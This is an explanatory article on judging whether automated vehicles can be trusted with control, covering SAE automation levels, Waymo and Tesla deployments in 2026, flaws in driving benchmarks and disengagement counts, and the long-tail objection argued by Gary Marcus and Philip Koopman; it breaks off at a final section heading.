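# Self-driving cars: judging whether an automated vehicle can be trusted with control

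## What handing over control means, and which vehicles do it today

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose computers steer, brake and accelerate it for some or all of a journey, using cameras and other sensors to track the road and the traffic. Modern self-driving cars grew out of races that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held between 2004 and 2007, in which teams sent driverless vehicles across a desert and later through a mock town. Google hired several of the engineers in 2009 for its own self-driving project, which later became a separate company, Waymo. In 2020 Waymo opened a taxi service in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. Carmakers have meanwhile sold millions of cars that steer themselves while a driver watches.

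The term "self-driving" has several meanings, which makes a company's claim hard to judge. People use it for cars with no driver present, for cars in which nobody is doing the driving, and for cars in which software does any part of the driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the "levels" companies quote, advises against the term. Two narrower terms are more useful. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all of the driving within stated conditions, with no person watching the road. Driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road and remains the driver.

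### Who is driving at each level

The standard's six levels divide the work between person and system:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Shared | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when alerted | Limited conditions |
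| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

When the system cannot continue, the fallback is for a person to take over or for the vehicle to bring itself to a safe stop. The limited conditions are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the maker designed the system. Engineers call them the "operational design domain".

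Suppose a woman commutes from a suburb to an office downtown. She drives through residential streets, joins a freeway that is usually jammed, and finishes with a mile on city streets. This morning a road crew has closed a lane just before her exit.

With a level 2 system, she is the driver for the whole trip. The car may keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead throughout, but a level 2 system cannot recognise some events, and the closed lane may be one of them. The definition does not require the system to warn her, so she has to watch for the cones and steer around them herself.

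A level 3 system lets a driver read email in a freeway traffic jam. If the system encounters a road closure it can't handle, it sounds an alert and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the driver looks up and takes the wheel. The driver doesn't have to watch the road but must stay awake and able to respond to the alert. SAE International compares this to noticing a ringing telephone without having listened for it. Under the standard, a driver who falls asleep is still the fallback, the person expected to take over, because the levels are based on the role the designer assigned to the driver, whether or not the driver is performing it.

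At level 4 the commuter may sleep. If her own car has a level 4 freeway feature, the car alerts her before the exit and brings itself to a safe stop if she does not wake. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard's terms, distinguishes trips on which a person must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips on which a person must do so "in order to reach your destination". A level 3 commute is the first type. This level 4 commute is the second, so if she sleeps through the alert she risks only failing to reach her destination. In a level 4 taxi she never drives, provided that her home, her office and the roads between them all lie inside the service area.

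Level 5 removes that restriction. A level 5 car, which nobody sells, could go anywhere in its part of the world that a typically skilled driver could, though it might still pull over to wait out a blizzard.

"Safe stop" has a broader meaning than a passenger might expect. The standard's term is "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Parking on the shoulder qualifies, but so can stopping in the car's lane. That may be the best option available, even though it may leave the passenger sitting in traffic.

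A driverless taxi can often get help from staff elsewhere before abandoning a trip. In remote assistance, these staff supply information the vehicle requests or suggest a path, but the automated system still does all the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. If the remote worker steers and brakes over a wireless link, a human is driving. A system that relies on such a person for its fallback is at level 3, even if the car is empty, so anyone assessing a vehicle with "no driver on board" should ask what the remote staff can do.

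A level number also means little without the operating conditions. A level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build than an airport shuttle on an enclosed track, and such shuttles have met the level 4 definition for decades. Operating conditions can be specific, and they change. In the summer of 2026, Waymo's *Where you can go*, a page of service maps, listed 315 square miles of metropolitan Phoenix at all hours. In October 2026 the company announced nearly 250 more square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, as Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). Evidence from the streets Waymo already served may or may not carry over to the new ones.

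### From sensor data to motion

Driving consists of the same subtasks whether a person or an automated system does it. SAE International lists these as steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. Its standard excludes choosing the destination and route from the driving task.

Engineers have traditionally built the software as a chain of steps. The car's sensors produce images and distance measurements many times a second, and the first step, perception, turns them into a model of the scene that includes objects such as trucks, cyclists and traffic cones. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, while Tesla relies on cameras. Prediction then estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. It usually produces several possible paths with a probability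 for each, because a driver in the next lane, for example, may let the car in or close the gap. Planning compares the paths the car could take, penalises those that come too close to a predicted path or break a traffic rule, and picks one. A controller converts the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration, and the cycle repeats with new sensor data.

An error early in such a chain affects the later stages. If the perception system misclassifies the cones as litter, the planner can work perfectly and still send the car into the closed lane.

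Newer systems replace much of the chain with one neural network. Engineers train the network on recorded driving to map sensor data directly to a path or to control commands, instead of writing separate rules for each step. Tesla moved its software in this direction in 2024. The network can pick up cues that engineers did not think to include in the list of objects passed between stages. But it is harder to check, because an investigator can often find which stage of a chain went wrong, while a single network has fewer points to inspect. Retraining it to fix one fault can also change its behaviour elsewhere. Many designs fall between the two, with a large learned core and separate checks on the path it proposes.

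### What is on the road in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put the fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in October and reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo does not publish a breakdown by city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg estimates from the start of September of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Those three would account for roughly two thirds of the fleet. Waymo had only a few dozen cars in several of the newer cities.

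Waymo has launched in 15 cities but does not necessarily serve all 15 on a given day. Its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gave the total as 14 at the beginning of September, and Las Vegas became the fifteenth on 14 September, as Chen reported in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (2026). In mid-November, however, Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) gave 13 operating areas, citing the company. San Antonio is probably one of the two missing places, because Waymo had opened there and then suspended the service, according to 商傳媒's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The other may be missing because of how the company draws the boundary of an "area".

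The best figures for rides come from California, where operators must report to the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, and that its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. *Fortune* reported in November that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week nationwide.

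Waymo enters a city in stages, according to its announcements. Its cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel, then carry employees with no specialist on board, then invited members of the public, and finally anyone with the app. In Dallas, the service opened to invited riders in February 2026 and to everyone in August. Freeway driving comes later still. Waymo had opened freeways in five of its areas before it paused freeway driving nationwide in November.

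Tesla is harder to classify because it sells one system and operates another under similar names. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the feature that private owners buy, is level 2 driver assistance. Tesla told California's regulator this in February 2026, arguing that cars with the feature are not "autonomous vehicles" under state law. It also opposed a proposal to bar level 2 services from using words such as "robotaxi". *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service (2026)*, a hostile but well-documented blog post, compares the two positions and reports that a California judge had found two months earlier that the company's marketing of "Full Self-Driving" violated the state's advertising law.

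Tesla's taxis run without drivers in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but those in the San Francisco Bay Area still have them, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. In Dallas, the company's Model Y taxis have run around the clock with no safety operator in the driver's seat since 11 November, according to IT之家's Chinese article *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). The article also cites Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, which lists 608,130 miles without a safety monitor in Dallas between 22 January and 18 October. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put the whole fleet at one million unsupervised miles in September. Waymo had driven more than 270 million by the end of June.

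Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so its passengers cannot drive it. Service began in Austin on 3 September 2026 and reached Dallas in November. On the day of the launch, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an audit. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will examine the data behind Tesla's certificate, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain federal standards do not apply to such a car. Those standards deal mainly with equipment and crash protection, so a clean audit would not show how well the software drives.

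Registrations are a poor guide to the size of a service. On 17 November, Texas had 1,507 driverless Teslas registered, including 773 Cybercabs, and 1,321 Waymo vehicles, but IT之家 cautions that a registered car may not yet carry passengers. Hale found in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) that 1,107 Cybercabs were registered by the end of the month and riders had logged 518 of them. Waymo's registrations are also a poor guide, since Bloomberg's September estimates for its four Texas cities total only about 500 cars.

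In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide have carried passengers without a driver in parts of several large cities, including Beijing and Guangzhou. Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025, a figure now a year old. Level 3 deployment has progressed less. Mercedes-Benz offered its level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada, for use on certain freeways at restricted speeds. *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)*, an anonymous consumer guide and so a weak source, described level 3 for private buyers as stalling.

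### "It can drive this route" and "it is safe enough to be left in charge"

Companies make two claims about these vehicles, often together. The first is that the vehicle can drive a particular route, and a single completed trip is strong evidence of that. The second is that it is safe enough to be left in charge, which no single trip can prove. This claim covers every trip the system will make within its operating conditions with nobody in the driver's seat to correct it, including trips on which a sensor fails or a child runs out from behind a van.

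A car can drive well on a few rides without being safe enough to run as a large service. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 trips. A reporter who takes 20 rides has a 98% chance (0.999²⁰) of seeing nothing wrong and truthfully writing that the car drove well. At about 51,000 rides a day, the volume of Waymo's California service, the same system would make about 50 dangerous errors daily.

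When a supervised car completes a route, both the car and the driver contribute to the result, which reveals little about what would have happened if the driver hadn't braked. A Level 2 system can therefore build up an impressive record of trips that is only indirect evidence of whether the car could drive safely without a supervisor.

A level number also does not show how well a system drives. SAE International states that manufacturers assign levels according to what they intend a system to do, that no set of tests can conclusively verify a level, and that the label implies no judgement of performance. A prototype designed for level 4 counts as level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. A regulator or an insurer can learn from the label which duties the company means to take away from the human. To judge whether the system performs those duties well enough,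 they need evidence of how a stated version of the software drives on stated roads.

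## Judging demonstrations, test scores and disengagement counts

Long before a company has driverless miles to report, it can show a demonstration drive, a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of driving tasks for software) and a count of how often its test drivers took over. All three measure something real about the software, but a company can improve all three without making the car any safer.

### Demonstrations

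Around 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, took a ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he recalled that the ride was perfect and that he had thought the technology "was very close". Waymo opened its driverless taxi service about six years after the ride and took roughly six more to reach its present size.

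The blog post *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* quotes Karpathy, who explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. This is an engineer's rule of thumb that nobody has measured. If it holds, a system that gives a flawless ride nine times out of ten has had only a fifth of the work needed to reach five nines.

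The company giving a demonstration usually picks the route, time and weather, and it may have rehearsed. It also chooses which video to release. If a car completes a difficult route only half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one clean recording. Karpathy puts the least weight on a prepared demonstration and a little more on one that the visitor can interact with. A city official offered a ride should therefore name the destination on the day and ask whether remote staff helped during the trip.

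A ride that goes wrong is more informative than one that goes well. If a car makes a dangerous mistake during 20 rides, a claim that it makes one such mistake per 10,000 rides becomes hard to believe, because at that rate the chance of seeing one in 20 rides would be about 0.2%.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Test benchmarks give every system the same situations and the same scoring rule. In an open-loop test, the software receives recorded sensor data from a human's drive and proposes a path for the next few seconds. A program measures the distance between that path and the one the human took. The proposed path never affects the sensor data that follow. In a closed-loop test, the software's commands move a simulated car, so the next sensor data depend on the car's new position, and other road users may react to the car.

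The difference matters because small errors add up. Suppose that at the start of every second a planner turns the car half a degree too far to the left, at a speed of 10 metres per second (22 mph). After one second the car is 9 centimetres off. An open-loop test that looks one second ahead puts the car back on the human's path before each new prediction, so the error never grows. In a closed-loop test each wrong turn starts from the last one:

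| Seconds driven | Open-loop error | Closed-loop distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 m | 0.09 m |
| 2 | 0.09 m | 0.26 m |
| 4 | 0.09 m | 0.87 m |
| 6 | 0.09 m | 1.83 m |
| 10 | 0.09 m | 4.80 m |

After four seconds the wheels are roughly on the lane line, and after ten the car is in the next lane. A good planner would correct the drift. But engineers often train planners on recordings of competent drivers, which contain few examples of a car out of position, so the planner may do worse the further it strays. An open-loop test can't show whether a planner would recover.

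Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, call this the snowball effect. They compared published results for seven planners and found no significant relation between distance from the human's path and closed-loop score. UniAD, a well-known camera-based system, had the smallest open-loop error of the seven but the second-lowest closed-loop score. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covered more simulated towns than earlier studies and found an even weaker correlation than those studies did. Researchers still use open-loop tests because they are quick and repeatable, while a closed-loop run can take hours per model and its score can vary between runs.

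### Scoring well without looking

For some years the usual open-loop test used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner built for this test that had no cameras and received the car's speed, acceleration and heading data, plus a command such as "turn left". Over three seconds, its path was on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. The average was 0.66 metres for the official release of UniAD, a camera-based system, and 0.46 metres for a version whose planner also received the car's own motion.

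The data mostly explained this result. In 73.9% of the nuScenes material, the car was driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is nearly always right. Li and colleagues then fed blank images to VAD, another camera-based planner. VAD could no longer detect anything, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the original images but set the speed input to 100 metres per second, its planned paths were off by about 200 metres.

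A planner's collision score on nuScenes could also improve without its planned paths becoming safer. UniAD has an optional last step that bends the planned path away from other road users. That step cut its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate at which the path ran into the kerb from 1.72% to 7.83%. The standard scores didn't count kerb collisions, so the change looked like an improvement.

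### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Two newer tests came partly in response. NAVSIM leaves out the easiest scenes and scores the outcome of a plan, whatever the human did. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second path, and a program then plays that path out among the recorded traffic. The score in the first version is

no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12,

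so one serious failure can wipe out everything else. The other cars follow their recorded tracks regardless, and for that reason *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, classes the first version as an open-loop test with better scoring. The second version adds another stage, in which the planner has to continue from artificially rendered viewpoints near its expected position, with traffic that reacts.

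Bench2Drive tests driving software entirely in closed loop, on 220 short routes with 44 kinds of hazard in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route with no other violations still scores 50 out of 100. The success rate is the better figure to ask for, because it counts only routes completed without a violation.

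Scores have climbed quickly. On Bench2Drive, UniAD completes 16% of routes cleanly and TFv6, a system from 2026, completes 82%, according to Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists a planner that matches the human driver's score on the first version of NAVSIM, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OSWAM*, report the same for ordinary scenes in the second. The match with the human driver does not hold on the hardest NAVSIM scenes, as a comparison by Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, shows.

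| Test | High score from 2026 sources | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 94.8 (DriveZero) | 94.8, human driver |
| NAVSIM v2, ordinary scenes | 90.3 (OSWAM) | 90.3, human driver |
| NAVSIM v2, hardest scenes | 48.1 (ZTRS) | 14.2, planner with no cameras |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 94.7 (TFv6) | 97.0, rule-based driver that reads the simulator's own data |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 82.1% (TFv6) | 92.3%, the same rule-based driver |

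A planner can match the human score on NAVSIM without driving as safely as a human. In the first version, the human driver gets 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions and loses points mainly for modest progress. DrivoR, a camera-based planner with a total of 93.7, gets 99.0 for collisions and makes up some of the difference by travelling further. Its simulated car was at fault in a collision in about one scene in a hundred. That figure cannot be converted into a crash rate. At four seconds a scene, it would imply a crash about every seven minutes, and it is so high partly because NAVSIM selects for difficult moments.

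Löwens and colleagues also tested how much a NAVSIM score depends on seeing the traffic. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with data stored from earlier drives past the same spot. The planner then knew the road layout and its own speed, but not which cars or pedestrians were present or whether the light was red. It still scored 91.1, partly because the human driver in many scenes had already begun to brake when the recording started, so the car's initial speed reflected the situation ahead. A cautious path also rarely hits anything within four seconds.

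Bench2Drive was much harder to pass without cameras. Its routes start from a standstill and last far longer, and the same substitution cut DrivoR's driving score from 61.0 to 34.7. Length alone doesn't explain the difference. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop test with long but mostly straight routes, the planner scored 32.2 without cameras and 36.4 with them, so a test also has to contain traffic that forces the planner to react.

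*Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a second paper by the team behind the TFv6 comparison (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues), describes faults in Bench2Drive itself. A standard controller turns each planned path into steering, but it often discards the planner's steering and aims for the next point on the route instead. With that behaviour switched off, UniAD's score on a ten-route subset fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. A dummy program that ignored all sensors and followed the route at a constant 5 metres per second scored 48.6. Scores from ten routes are noisy, but it is a bad sign for the test that the dummy came so close to two widely cited systems. The comfort score had a worse fault. It counted comfortable seconds, so a stuck car kept raising its score, and across eight systems the score had a 0.97 correlation with time spent standing still.

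*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that each route is about 150 metres long, contains one hazard, and lies in a simulated town that may have been used to train the software. This is a reasonable setting for judging a taxi that never leaves its mapped area, but it doesn't show how the taxi would respond to something new in that area.

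*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested this with pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that the software has never encountered, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would. Across seven systems, the success rate fell by 22.8% on average. In the most extreme case, a wall blocked the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest systems went from near-perfect scores to zero, including one equipped with lidar, which should have detected the wall regardless of the picture. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that good performance on tests does not establish safety in use, and the wall result illustrates his point. These are research systems, however, so neither their failures nor their high scores show how a Waymo taxi would perform.

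### From the simulator to the road

The newer tests at least agree with one another. Wang and colleagues found eight systems with published scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) ran five planners on both tests and got the same order on each. The main exception in Wang and colleagues' set was SafeDrive, which ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. They attribute the difference to penalties for driving too slowly. This is doubtful because, by their own account, the scoring rules used for this comparison don't count slow driving in the driving score.

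Two simulations can agree without either matching real driving. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the second version of NAVSIM, has the same limitation because it checks the test's scores against another simulator, nuPlan. Direct comparisons with real vehicles are rarer.

Engineers at Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company and carmaker, tested six versions of their driving software in a learned simulator and in real cars. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports the results for two faults, dangerous lane changes and late braking. The simulator ranked the six versions in the same order as the road tests did, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 in magnitude. That is encouraging, but six versions are very few. With six points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. Xiaomi also chose which two faults to report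 as examples.

*Sim2Val* (2025) compares road and simulator results event by event. The researchers took intersections, curves and stops from real test drives, replayed the first two seconds of each, and let the software drive the next eight in simulation. The simulated car's distances from the lane centre and from the nearest road user correlated highly with those recorded on the road. The researchers use this correlation to get more precise estimates from a small amount of road data. They measure the simulator's error on events that they have in both forms, then use it to correct the results from a much larger set of simulated events. In the ideal case, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of road events needed for a given precision to about a fifth (1 − 0.9² = 0.19).

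A simulator can reproduce everyday quantities such as lane position and following distance well while getting rare collisions wrong. Ranking software versions is also easier than measuring their crash rates. A simulator that ranks versions correctly helps engineers decide which to release, but an insurer needs to know how often the better version crashes, and neither study provides evidence on that.

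### Disengagement counts

A disengagement occurs when a test driver or the system itself ends automated driving. Companies' figures for miles per disengagement aren't comparable, even though they come from real roads, partly because definitions of a disengagement differ. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) counted every exit from automated mode, and noted that certain California rules count only some safety-related exits. The same year of driving would therefore give very different totals under the two definitions.

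Test drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to danger. In one example from the Waymo paper, a car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, and the test driver, who can see that the person isn't going to cross, takes over to keep up speed. How often drivers take over depends on the streets and on their instructions, so a company can lower its count by changing either one. Suppose two companies run identical software, but one tests downtown and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, while the other tests in quiet suburbs and tells them to wait. The second will report far fewer disengagements while taking more risk at each difficult moment.

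It is more useful to know what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Schwall and colleagues, all Waymo employees, tried to work this out for 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with test drivers at the wheel. For each disengagement, they simulated what the same version of the software would have done from the moment of takeover. If the simulated car's path overlapped with another road user's recorded path, they modeled how that person would have braked or swerved and checked whether the two still made contact.

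In simulation, 27 disengagements led to contact, fewer than 0.1% of the total. Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts in the same data, including one during 65,000 additional miles without a driver, so the estimated total without the test drivers' help is 47. Two of the 20 would also have been somewhat worse without that help, and the paper includes them in its count of 29 simulated events. The percentage implies at least 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 230 miles or so. Almost none had any bearing on a crash, which is a good reason to distrust the raw count.

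None of the 47 contacts was hard enough for the researchers to expect severe injuries, though five of the simulated ones were hard enough to set off an airbag. In one of those five, a driver was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. The simulated car braked to a stop, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve, which counted against Waymo. In other simulations, the outcome depends on Waymo's private models of how people react, which give a single response where real drivers would vary. The paper calls such simulations informative but not definitive. The results are also for software from 2019.

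Even so, the estimate matters for any company that still has people behind the wheel. Waymo's test drivers prevented more contacts than the cars had. A supervised fleet's crash record can therefore make the software look more than twice as safe as it is, and the error may be larger for a less mature system.

### A checklist for capability claims

- Which software version produced the result, and will the same version carry passengers?
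- Who chose the route or the scenes, and how many attempts did the company leave out?
- Could the software's own mistakes affect what it met next, and for how many seconds?
- What does a program with no cameras score on the same test?
- How many points does a collision cost, and how often did one occur?
- If the evidence comes from a simulator, who has compared it with real vehicles, and did they compare crashes or only everyday driving?
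- If the claim rests on disengagements, what counted as one, on which roads, and how many would have ended in a collision?

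## Judging the objection that rare situations defeat these systems

Even a careful test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include or happened to record. Gary Marcus has argued since 2016 that traffic produces an endless supply of untested situations, and that software trained on examples handles them badly. He concludes that good average performance is no reason to trust the car.

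### Marcus's argument

Marcus set out this objection in full in August 2023, in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*. California had just let Cruise and Waymo run driverless taxis across San Francisco at all hours, and within a week a driverless car was stuck in wet concrete. Marcus wrote that nobody can list everything that might turn up on a road, and that "there's always something new" however much data engineers collect.

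Rare situations are only a problem if the software can't handle them, so the argument also depends on a claim that machine learning copes badly with novelty. Marcus ran experiments in the 1990s in which small neural networks generalised slightly beyond their training examples but made systematic errors further out. He thinks the same is true of today's much larger networks. In a 2016 interview that he reprints in the 2023 essay, he imagined a car meeting a parade. A person who knew little about parades would see the crowd and wait, but a car trained to recognise individual pedestrians might not make sense of the crowd.

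In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* (around August 2024), Marcus discusses a real crash in which a car failed to recognise an overturned double trailer. He wants cars to follow a general rule, "don't run into big things", that works for a trailer at any angle. He thinks neural networks have no good way to acquire such rules, and that more recordings of ordinary driving would not help because the next odd event would still fall outside them. He favours combining networks with explicit rules and reasoning.

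An average over mostly easy miles can therefore look excellent while the car remains unreliable in the situations most likely to kill someone. Marcus was already making this point at a seminar in November 2017, when he said that 80% accuracy might do for a recommendation engine but not for an autonomous vehicle, according to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI’s Limitations* (2017). In October 2023 he wrote that he expected driverless cars to become reliable eventually, and safer than human drivers, but only after fundamental research had produced AI that can reason.

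Two roboticists share some of his doubts for different reasons. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues from statistics. Rodney Brooks, who has founded several robot companies, is more concerned with how much human help the taxis need and how slowly new technology spreads.

Koopman also defines surprises more broadly. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he points out that a combination can be new even when every element of the scene is familiar. For example, a car at a fixed stop sign should stop and then go when the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is leaning on the pole. But if a road worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign.

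### The arithmetic of a long tail

A distribution has a long tail when many kinds of very rare event together make up a large share of the total. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles and are each tested for a billion miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
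|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | 100 | About 1,000 |
| Miles per surprise after engineers fix every kind seen | No known surprises left | 1.01 million |

The two cars have the same record at the end of testing, but repairs then make one nearly perfect and leave the other almost unchanged. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety.

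Real traffic probably lies somewhere between these extremes. Suppose surprises again occur once per million miles overall, but there are a million kinds. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on.

| Most common kinds fixed | Surprises removed | Miles per remaining surprise | Rarest kind fixed occurs once per |
|---|---|---|---|
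| 100 | 36% | 1.6 million | 1.4 billion miles |
| 1,000 | 52% | 2.1 million | 14 billion miles |
| 10,000 | 68% | 3.1 million | 144 billion miles |
| 100,000 | 84% | 6.3 million | 1.4 trillion miles |

After a thousand successful repairs, nearly half the surprises remain. Each tenfold increase in repairs removes another 16% of the original total, and the remaining kinds of surprise become extremely rare. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so if every car in the country recorded everything, the hundred-thousandth kind would turn up about twice a year.

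Nobody has measured the true distribution, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. But an operator could get some idea of it from its incident log. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of surprises (the Good–Turing estimate). After a billion miles, that chance is close to zero for Koopman's first car and about 99% for his second. In the example with a million kinds, it is about 63%.

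The result depends on how finely someone sorts the incidents. A company that puts every construction site in one category will appear to have encountered few new kinds of incident, so someone outside the company should set the categories beforehand.

### Unfamiliar situations and dangerous ones

Few people dispute that unusual situations keep arising. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars kept meeting situations they had no scripted response for. The claim that learned systems fail in such situations is more open to challenge.

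A situation can be rare without being hard. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) makes this point even about cases that never came up in development. A camel in a field beside the road is very unusual, but the car doesn't need to respond to it. *nuReasoning* (2026), a collection of unusual driving scenes, applies this idea when selecting scenes, so a strange object counts only if it makes the car do something, such as brake.

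Situations that defeat learned software can look ordinary to a human. *SPHINX* (2026) lists a sudden cut-in, a hidden pedestrian and a stationary obstacle among the situations in which research systems typically fail. Most experienced drivers have met all three, so "rare" must mean rare in the training data, which is also how Koopman defines an edge case.

The painted wall in the Fail2Drive tests is good evidence for Marcus's view, but the average drop in success across those tests was far smaller than the drop at the wall, so most of what the systems had learned carried over. Learned software seems to generalise unevenly. That is better than Marcus suggests, but it still makes these systems hard to judge, because no one can tell in advance which changes will cause a sharp drop in success.

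Engineers can also build something close to the rule that Marcus wants. A car doesn't have to identify an overturned trailer if its lidar detects a solid object ahead and its software brakes for solid objects. Koopman's 2018 talk describes such a design, in which a learned "doer" proposes a path and a simpler conventional "checker" blocks any path that enters an unsafe region. Marcus's objection is therefore weaker against a mixed design than against a single network. It still applies because the checker relies on perception to locate obstacles, and Koopman regarded perception as the part that nobody knew how to validate.

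### What more data can do

Liu and Feng (2022) argue mathematically, in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, that ordinary driving data teaches little about danger. To train a network, engineers take a batch of examples, calculate an adjustment to the network from each one, and apply the average. In Liu and Feng's model, the useful signal in that average comes entirely from dangerous events, and ordinary driving adds only noise. If one example in a million is dangerous, the average over all the data has at least a million times the variance of an average that keeps only the dangerous examples' contributions. The factor of a million assumes that the adjustments are about as large for ordinary examples as for dangerous ones.

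This supports Marcus's point about more data of the same kind, but it also suggests a remedy, training on the dangerous events alone. Liu and Feng add that the software needs near misses in which the car did well, as well as crashes. The nuReasoning team used a large AI model to pick out unusual clips from driving logs. Other researchers use language models to invent dangerous scenes for simulators, although Koopman said in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of".

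Waymo, the market leader, accepts part of this objection. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that deploying the cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo benefits from this view because it has a 15-year head start, but the view is still striking from a company with so much data. Koopman adds that retraining on a known failure may not fix it, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses. He suspects that newer single-network designs are harder to correct, but calls this speculation.

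### Limiting the service

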